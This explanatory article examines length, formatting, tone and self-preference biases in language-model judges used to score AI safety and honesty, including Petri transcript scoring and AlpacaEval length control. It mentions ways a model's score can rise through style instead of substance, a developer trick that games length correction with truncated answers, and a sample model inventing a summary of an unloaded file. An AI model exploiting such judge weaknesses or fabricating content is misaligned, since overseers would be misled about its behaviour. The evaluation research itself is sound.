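# Length, Style and Self-Preference Biases of Language-Model Judges in Safety and Honesty Scoring

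## How does a language-model judge score safety and honesty, and what counts as a bias?

Developers of large language models test each new version for safety, meaning roughly whether it helps people do harm, and for honesty, meaning whether it misleads its users. Much of this behaviour only shows up in free-form text, which can't be marked against an answer key, and one round of tests can produce thousands of answers. Human grading is slow and expensive at that scale, so developers often use another language model as the grader. The literature calls this model an LLM-as-a-judge, an autograder or a judge. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) loosely define a judge as a model that receives an item and some context, usually a prompt template, and produces an evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

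Anthropic has used Petri, a judge-based scoring tool, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an answer's length, layout, apologies and confident tone can all affect the judge's score. This matters most when a developer compares two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training or release history). The later checkpoint may get a better honesty score because it has become more honest, or because it has picked up a writing style that the judge scores highly.

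### From one answer to a reported score

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), a study of safety judges, gives the example of a user who asks for ten tweets claiming that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory. Suppose the model under test writes the tweets. The evaluator puts the prompt and the answer into a template with a rubric, which is a written standard for what the judge should look for and how it should report it. A simple safety rubric might require the judge to label an answer unsafe if it spreads misinformation or helps someone cause harm, and safe otherwise. The judge returns "unsafe", and a script records a 0 (a safe answer would get a 1). The evaluator repeats these steps for every other prompt in the test set, and the share of 1s becomes the model's safety score.

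This is pointwise judging, in which the judge grades one answer alone. The verdict can also be a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie. The evaluator might pair the tweets with another model's answer that declines to write them and explains what condensation trails are. A judge with a safety rubric should pick the second answer. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons, over many prompts, in which the judge prefers that model's answer.

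Honesty takes a bit more care to score. For example, a user attaches a report and asks for a summary, but the file fails to load. In one answer, the model summarises what such a report would probably contain. In the other, it admits that there is no file to read and asks the user to paste the text. A pointwise honesty judge should fail the first answer and pass the second, and a pairwise judge should choose the second. The invented summary might be accurate by luck, so the rubric has to specify whether the judge is scoring honesty or correctness. The judge's template also has to include the fact that the file never loaded. Otherwise, the invented summary looks like the better answer, since it is fluent and does what the user asked.

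In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers should not affect the verdict, but it often does. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky answer pairs. MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. A common precaution is to run both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times.

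### Petri: scoring whole conversations

Petri applies the same steps to long conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, typically a paragraph describing a situation worth exploring. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and talks to the target model, by default for up to 30 turns, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic released the first version in October 2025, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri.

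Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, and the judge scores each one from 1 to 10. safety-research's *Scorer*, the documentation for an earlier version, describes one honesty dimension as the target deceiving its user intentionally and "at its own initiative", and one safety dimension as the target cooperating with people who want to misuse it for clearly harmful aims. A higher score is worse on most dimensions, but better on a few, such as "admirable". Some dimensions rate the audit itself, for instance whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario.

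The judge reads every branch of the conversation, including those the auditor tried and abandoned. For each dimension it scores above 1, it also writes a justification that points to particular messages, so a person can check the score. This check is useful because the sample custom rubric in the earlier documentation describes only the ends of its scale, from no power-seeking at 1 to active attempts to acquire power at 10, and leaves the judge to interpret the scores in between. The documentation recommends comparing a sample of scores with the transcripts by hand.

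Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) averages 1,086 scores for each target model. Researchers ran each model on 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, which produced 362 transcripts, and three judges scored each transcript once. The published averages range from 0 to 1, but *Petri 2.0* warns that they are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because the absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* also recommends comparing runs scored with the same rubric, on the grounds that judges are reasonably consistent within one rubric.

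This advice is sensible, but taking the difference between two runs only removes judge error that affects both equally, such as when the judge is half a point too harsh on everyone. Error tied to a habit that only one model has stays in the difference. This can happen when two checkpoints have different writing styles.

### Bias, noise and legitimate preference

A judge is biased when a feature that is irrelevant to the quality being scored systematically affects its verdicts. Random error may lead a judge to give the same transcript a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, but these differences mostly cancel over several hundred transcripts. A bias shifts scores in the same direction each time, so a larger test only makes the wrong average look more certain.

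On LLMBar, little of the judge's error appears to average out over repeated votes. Yang and colleagues sampled the same small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, several times and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the judge kept repeating its mistakes. Some of those mistakes probably reflect hard questions and a weak model more than bias, but extra votes from the same judge do not correct them, whatever their cause.

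*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a clearer case of error in one direction. Evaluators often put a few example verdicts into the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. An equal skew toward rejection left the rate close to that consensus. Random error would not produce that pattern. The irrelevant feature is the mix of examples in the judge's own prompt, so it would affect every model scored with that prompt.

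Noise and bias are easy to confuse. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation inflate the measured bias of judges, especially fragile ones. The paper acknowledges that the noise may instead reveal bias that was already there, and its experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Agreement statistics don't help much, because both erratic grading and constant leniency or harshness can lower them. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) analyse a simulated case where human and automatic graders seem to disagree badly. Agreement rises substantially once they subtract each grader's constant leniency or harshness.

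Deciding which features are irrelevant is harder. A longer answer may be better because it says more. If someone asks about an accidental overdose, an answer that lists the warning signs and gives a poison helpline is longer than one that just recommends a doctor, and a judge should score it higher for safety. Repeating the same warning three times would add the same length but should not raise the score. Relevance also depends on the rubric. Saying "I'm not sure" has little bearing on whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, but it can determine whether the answer is honest. Researchers can therefore list biasing features only after they define the quality that the judge is supposed to score.

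### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. Suppose people label 100 answers as safe or unsafe, and a judge then labels the same answers. The counts below are invented, but the error rates come from an example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| | Judge's label: safe | Judge's label: unsafe | Total |
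|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly unsafe | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

"Truly" here means according to the human standard the evaluator has chosen. The true rate, θ, is 60%. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly safe answers that the judge labels safe, here 54 out of 60, or 0.9. Specificity, q0, is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, here 28 out of 40, or 0.7. The judge is right on 82 out of 100 answers, but it passes 12 of the 40 unsafe ones. The resulting safety score is 66%, six points too high.

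The size of that error depends on the model under test as well as on the judge. Lee and colleagues give the expected score as

expected score = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

which is 0.6θ + 0.3 in this example. At a true rate of 75% the two kinds of mistake happen to balance. Below that the judge flatters the model, and above it the judge is too severe: a model with 90% safe answers would score 84%. A real improvement from 60% to 90% would thus appear as a rise from 66% to 84%, 18 points instead of 30. The multiplier, 0.6 here, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. An evaluator who knows both error rates can run the equation backwards to estimate the true rate.

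Lee and colleagues call any gap between the expected score and the true rate a bias, and an imperfect judge usually has one even if its error rates are stable. In a narrower sense, a judge is biased when its error rates change with an irrelevant feature. For example, if a new checkpoint opens every answer with an apology, the judge might pass 20 of the 40 unsafe answers instead of 12. The score would rise from 66% to 74%, although the number of safe answers is still 60.

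### Two ways to detect a bias

One way to test for a bias is a restyling test, which edits an answer, keeps its content, and checks whether the verdict changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." to the start of answers like the chemtrail tweets and left the rest unchanged. They showed the judge both versions, in both orders, and asked which was safer. The right verdict is a tie, so if the judge keeps choosing the apologetic version, the apology must be the cause. This is more direct evidence than any comparison of unedited answers can give.

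An edit like this is evidence of bias only if it doesn't affect how safe the answer is. Another of their edits adds a fake source to the answer. They treat this as unrelated to safety, but a made-up citation arguably makes misinformation more persuasive, so a judge may be right to mark it down. The size of the effect can also mislead, because it depends on which answers are compared. In a second test, they edited one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against a different model changed. An apology generally had a much smaller effect in this test, probably because the two answers also differed in substance.

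Edits by a language model also change things nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score answers during training and work much like pointwise judges. It found that GPT-4o fixed typos even when told to change only one unrelated attribute. The cleaner text scored better, and a simple before-and-after comparison wrongly counted that gain as an effect of the attribute. *RATE* instead compares two rewrites, one that changes the attribute and a second that changes it back, since both have had their typos fixed. In a test where the true effect should have been close to zero (whether a film review starts with a vowel), only the double rewrite gave an estimate of roughly zero. The method assumes that the stray changes are the same in both directions, which seems doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it pads an answer and drop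 them when it shortens one.

The other way is to regress many verdicts on features of the unedited answers. In the version Dubois and colleagues propose for pairwise judging, the outcome is whether the grader picked the first answer, and the predictors are the pair of models, the grader, and the difference in length. Each grader, human or machine, gets its own slope for length. If the judge's slope is steeper than the human one, the judge rewards length more than people do. Because the approach uses answers as models write them, it can show how much a feature matters across a whole evaluation.

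A regression alone cannot show that length caused the verdicts. Longer answers may also contain more information, and unless the evaluator measures that separately, the length slope will include its effect. When Reber and colleagues directly compared the average scores of long and short answers, the apparent effect of length was much larger than in their double-rewrite estimates. The human slope is a useful benchmark, but people may also be biased toward long answers.

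The best-known terms in this area come from an early paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It gave the name "verbosity bias" to a judge's preference for longer answers that are no better. To test for this bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answers 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Those judges are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest. The paper's other term, "self-enhancement bias", describes a judge's preference for its own answers, which later work mostly calls self-preference. For this bias, they could only compare the judges' win rates with those from human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and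 Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues did not settle whether the judges had a self-enhancement bias, partly because they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

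## Do judges prefer longer and more formatted answers?

Judges released since those early padding tests also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models as pairwise judges between April and June 2025. Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

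### Padded and truncated answers

The test used 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add no new facts, so the right verdict is a tie. The expanded versions were on average 2.8 times as long. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer text minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference for either length. A judge that picks the longer text 30 times, picks the shorter text 10 times and declares 10 ties gets 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4.

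A second test paired 25 long answers, each about 485 words, with copies that stop after roughly 40% of the text. The judge should pick the longer answer here because it is more complete. Claude did so every time and GPT-4o did so 96% of the time. The test is weak evidence by itself, since a judge that only counted words would also pass. But it makes it unlikely that Claude and GPT-4o had near-zero padding scores because they ignore length and completeness altogether, or because they dislike long answers of any kind.

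| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, combined method | Chose complete over truncated answer | Agreement with humans, simple prompt | Agreement with humans, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
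| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 58.0% | 69.5% |

(The truncation column is for the simple prompt.)

These scores are less precise than they look. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, and a judge choosing at random on all 50 pairs would score at least that far from zero almost half the time. Only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly beyond what chance would produce. The material is also flawed, because the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the score measures a preference for longer text, which isn't quite the same as a preference for padding. A judge that always rejected the rewritten version would score −0.36 instead of −1.

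Soumik also tried several ways to make the judges more reliable. The most successful on ordinary chat questions had the judge reason step by step, score each answer against a five-part rubric, and repeat the process with the answers in reverse order. On 400 comparisons that people had already labelled, this raised Claude's agreement with the human verdicts by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. However, it also raised the padding score for four of the five judges, and GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.28. An evaluator who chose a judging prompt only by its agreement with people could therefore increase the judge's preference for long answers without noticing.

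Judging each pair in both orders can also lower accuracy, because a verdict that changes with the order is counted as a tie. In LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, so these ties are all wrong, and scoring this way cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%.

### Judges from 2026

The direction of the bias seems to have changed since then, at least on questions with a definite answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared five judges from 2026 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers used 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result, one of them clearer and better organised. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one answer with redundant sentences. The researchers measured how often the padding changed the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they sent the original prompt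 again.

Padding the worse answer helped it only when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, changing 16 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. For the other six judges, the figure was between 0 and 3. Padding the better answer changed 7 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4 for GPT-4o, but 10 to 19 for the 2026 judges, including 14 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer judges therefore penalise padding, despite an instruction in the prompt not to let length influence the verdict.

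Lukassen and colleagues took most of their material from an earlier benchmark that padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding looks perfectly robust in that design, because this bias always favours the better answer. Evaluators have to pad each answer in turn to measure the whole effect.

It is debatable whether the penalty is a bias, as Lukassen and colleagues call it. The two original answers differ mainly in clarity, and redundant sentences make an answer less clear. If padding makes the clearer answer the more tedious one, a careful human might change their verdict too. Nobody collected human verdicts on the padded pairs, so the share of justified changes is unknown. Either way, the result matters for comparing checkpoints, because a wordier new version might gain points from a 2023 judge and lose points from a 2026 one even if the content of its answers is unchanged.

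Smaller recent models can still be biased towards longer answers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 school-level maths problems designed to expose this bias. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct solution 94.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, but Gemma 4 26B did so only 76.4% of the time. Warning Gemma about the bias in advance didn't help (75.4%), but asking it to check its own verdict for the bias afterwards raised its accuracy to 91.6%.

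### Length or information?

Most long answers, unlike padded ones, also say more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and is meant to be independent of length. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is roughly how much information the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy. On their account, length affects the win rate because longer answers usually carry more information.

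The test used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions in which a judge compares each answer with a reference answer. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 wrote the reference answers, wrote the test answers under various extra instructions, and judged between them. Without extra instructions, its win rate against itself is 50% by definition.

To change desirability, the researchers asked for answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the information mass about the same. All of these won well under 50% of comparisons. Answers pasted three times in a row, which tripled their length without adding information, also won less than 50%, so this judge did not reward length as such. To change information mass, the researchers asked for either concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones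 65.8%.

In a further test they asked the model to keep to particular word counts. The reference answers averaged 364 words.

| Average length of test answers (words) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

The win rate more than triples as answers grow from 146 to 708 words, then drops. Hu and colleagues think that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent, and that this loss outweighs the benefit of the extra information.

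The distinction is useful, but the formula is only a sketch, because it adds a probability to an entropy and the two have no common unit. The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. A request for a "detailed" answer may produce better explanations and examples as well as more information, which would raise desirability too. Hu and colleagues needed people to judge whether the extra information was worth having, because the experiment couldn't show this.

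### Human raters like long answers too

Twenty-five people who work with language models judged the same answers. The concise answers won 10.8% of the human comparisons and the detailed ones won 61.6%. GPT-4's figures were about 5 points higher in both cases, so the gap between concise and detailed answers was almost the same, at 51 points for people and 50 for GPT-4. If human preference is the standard, GPT-4 had hardly any length bias on these answers.

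Instructing the model to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2% with a language-model judge, and to 66.7% with human raters. A developer could therefore gain 20 points from the judge by adding a paragraph to the prompt, without retraining the model.

An earlier comparison by Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, was less favourable to judges. GPT-4 first compared pairs of answers that one small model had written to three creative writing prompts. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 nearly always chose it. The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers then compared judges' choices with human choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between pairs of conversations with an assistant. The people in the dataset also tended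 to choose the longer option. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with them when they did, but much less often when they chose the shorter one.

Saito and colleagues measure length bias as the judge's rate of disagreement with people when people preferred the shorter text, minus its rate when they preferred the longer one. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, both long out of date. They interpret these results as evidence that the judges favor longer answers more than people do.

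The measure can't quite support that reading. Imagine two human raters who each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. The second disagrees with the first 60% of the time when the first prefers the shorter answer, but only 40% of the time when the first prefers the longer one. The second rater therefore gets a bias score of 0.2, although both favor longer answers equally. Any two raters who favor longer answers and don't always agree will show some of this effect. It would be fairer to compare how often the judge and the people each chose the longer answer in the same set of pairs.

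*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared how much people and a model judge favour longer answers. It collected 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in 10 Indian languages, and had GPT-4-32K evaluate the same answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Both the people and GPT-4-32K leaned slightly towards longer answers. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4-32K chose the longer one around 60% of the time, and the people chose it slightly more often. The effect shrank once the difference passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers were more likely to contain gibberish, since the models weren't very good at these languages.

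Judges may have learned from people to prefer longer answers. Developers train many models on human choices between answers, and Hu and colleagues found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. All ten reward models they tested also scored detailed answers higher on average than ordinary ones, and concise answers lower. This fits their explanation that training passes the preference on, though they did not test it by retraining a judge on length-balanced data.

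Agreement with people is a reasonable standard for a general chat benchmark, which is meant to predict what users will like, but a weaker one for safety and honesty. If a rater passes a misleading answer because it is long and looks thorough, a judge that does the same is also wrong. One response is to use length-controlled win rates, which estimate the verdict for answers of equal length.

### Does style outweigh safety and accuracy?

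Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges respond to length and tone and give too little weight to everything else. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. They changed the judge's instructions so that it gave separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall verdict. Most of the models tested were versions of Llama-3-8B with different kinds of further training.

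These are the average correlations between each criterion and the overall score for four judges from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria, putting style first and neglecting safety. They note that one of the 8B models ranked above GPT-4, apparently because it gave long, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything.

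The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the same judge gave the overall verdict and all five criterion scores. The judge might pick an answer for its accuracy and then also give it a higher style score, as people often do when they rate something they already like. Style would then correlate almost perfectly with the overall score, even though accuracy decided the outcome. To rule this out, someone other than the judge would have to score the style.

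The criteria also overlap. A complete answer is more likely to be correct, and "style" is vague enough to cover most of what makes an answer good. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are not necessarily independent. In addition, most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety can't explain much of the difference in their overall scores, however much weight the judge gives it. A fair test would need models that differ a lot in safety and prompts that reveal the difference.

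Editing the answers gives better evidence because it isolates the effect of one change. Feuer and colleagues took the top-scoring model's answers, altered them all in the same way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the wording bland and repetitive lowered the score by 8%. Changing one important fact in each answer, such as "always" to "never", lowered it by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making the tone obnoxious and sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

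This shows that GPT-4o mini let many serious errors through, but not that it treats sarcasm as seven times worse than falsehood. The factual edit changed one claim, while the sarcastic edit rewrote the whole answer. GPT-4o mini may also have failed to detect many of the errors, in which case the problem is a lack of knowledge and not how it weighs accuracy against tone. A stronger judge, or a reference answer in the prompt, might fix a lack of knowledge but not a poor weighting. The compression instructions said to keep every factual claim, but shortening an answer that much probably removed some explanation that a reader would want.

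Newer judges are still sensitive to tone. Lukassen and colleagues had one answer in each pair rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The rewriting changed 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both answers in each pair were correct, so the test doesn't show whether tone would outweigh accuracy. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. For example, one angry answer opens with a question about whether everything has to be spelled out.

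Feuer and colleagues also built a benchmark, SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They treat world knowledge as the measure of honesty, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. But a model can be honest about how little it knows, or know a lot and still mislead people. In the earlier example of the report that failed to load, the honest answer required no world knowledge. If a judge's rankings disagree with a knowledge test, the judge may be poor at recognising accuracy, but the disagreement is only weak evidence of whether it recognises deception.

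Some of the disagreement with such tests also comes from human taste. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with fixed answers. The correlations were only somewhat higher for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the better of two answers, at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. With eight models these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a judge that copied human voters perfectly would still disagree with the tests.

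### Headings, lists and bold text

Formatting had a larger effect than padding in Soumik's experiments. Each of the 50 questions had two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik scored preferences the same way as for padding, with positive values for a preference for markdown, and averaged the scores over both answer orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B +0.40. GPT-4o was again the most neutral, at +0.10.

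To check whether the formatted answers were just easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers without knowing which position would hold the formatted one. They preferred markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two raters, one of them the author, are weak evidence of what people in general prefer. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is so far above 57% that a larger group of raters would be unlikely to match it.

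The preference for formatting also depends on the subject. For maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted answer every time. For creative writing, Pro's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Headings and lists are more useful in a worked solution than in a story, so part of the preference may be sensible. Watts and colleagues also noticed, from reading examples, that their human raters tended to like well-formatted answers.

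Yin and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026 to see whether judges would choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. For each of 500 maths problems, they paired a wrong solution that had typeset equations, step headings and labels with a correct solution in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. Some of the errors may be ordinary maths mistakes, since Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same solutions without the formatting.

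The two results are compatible. In Soumik's pairs the content is the same, so a judge that tends not to declare ties has little except formatting on which to base its choice. In Yin and colleagues' pairs, one answer is wrong, and a capable judge can check it. Yin and colleagues also used different judges, about a year newer, so some of the difference in results may reflect real improvement in the judges. Comparisons between two checkpoints of the same model are probably closer to Soumik's pairs, because many of the answers will be nearly equal in substance. Neither experiment separates the effect of lists from that of headings or bold text.

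Instructions to the judge help only a little. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the markdown score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, so most of the preference remained. In Yin and colleagues' test, warning the judges about formatting made all three slightly less accurate, but asking them to review their own verdicts raised accuracy to between 95.6% and 98.4%.

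Soumik mainly recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging. A simple script can strip the markup without the stray changes that a language model makes when it rewrites text. In a general quality benchmark, this would remove some real differences in readability. For a safety or honesty score, the loss is small because bold text and bullet points rarely affect whether an answer is dangerous or misleading.

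## How does length control work, and when does it remove too much?

Length control corrects a model's score after judging and leaves the answers and the judge's verdicts unchanged, because a script can't even out the length of answers as easily as it can strip their formatting. The best-known version, from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), estimates what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's.

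AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because people in the data its designers studied also tended to prefer long answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier.

### The regression

For each AlpacaEval instruction, the judge (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The correction starts by fitting a logistic regression with three terms, for the model, the length and the instruction:

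win probability = logistic(α + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less than 50%.

The model term, α, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction, and s is the standard deviation of d across instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function flattens large differences. Its value is 0.76 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, and it never exceeds 1. Increasing d from two standard deviations to three therefore adds almost nothing to the length term, which fits the idea that extra text soon stops affecting a judge's verdict.

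In the instruction term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how differently the two models respond to that difficulty. For instance, the baseline may be much stronger at coding than at anything else. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit α, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

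The last step sets d to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over instructions of logistic(α + ψ × γ)

The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline gets exactly 50% against itself, and if one model beats another 60% of the time, the second beats the first 40% of the time. Dividing the win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

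Suppose two models are equally good, so that α and ψ are both 0, and the length coefficient φ is 0.6. On an instruction where the first model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, so the first model's predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.46), or about 61%. Doubling the difference in length raises this probability only to 64%. Setting the length term to zero gives 50%, which is correct for two equally good models.

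The regression estimates φ from differences between instructions, which can be a problem when comparing checkpoints. If a new checkpoint's answers are always longer by nearly the same amount, d / s is large and tanh(d / s) is close to 1 on every instruction. A constant bonus for length then looks the same as a constant advantage in quality, and the correction may leave most of the bias in place.

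### Results from 2024

To test the correction, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the resulting win rates, in per cent.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
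| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after. Mixtral's barely varied after correction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between concise and detailed answers grew from 5.4 to 6.2 points, although it shrank relative to the model's average score, which roughly doubled. The remaining gaps aren't necessarily bias, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

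The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07). *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a later Arena ranking that included more models, and the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. It rose more, from 0.917 to 0.969, when the Arena ranking was also adjusted for length. The correction therefore clearly brings AlpacaEval closer to length-adjusted human votes, but it may only slightly improve how well AlpacaEval predicts ordinary human votes.

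Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises it for letting some companies test models privately and publish only selected scores.

### Deliberately truncated answers

A developer who understands the correction could try to exploit it by keeping a model's answers only where they are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others to a few characters. Every bad answer is then short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%.

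The safeguard is a mild penalty on large values of φ, a technique called regularisation. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what is left over. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of ordinary models. An alternative correction, which averages a model's win rates on its longer and shorter answers, was far easier to manipulate, with the same trick raising the score by 40.8 points.

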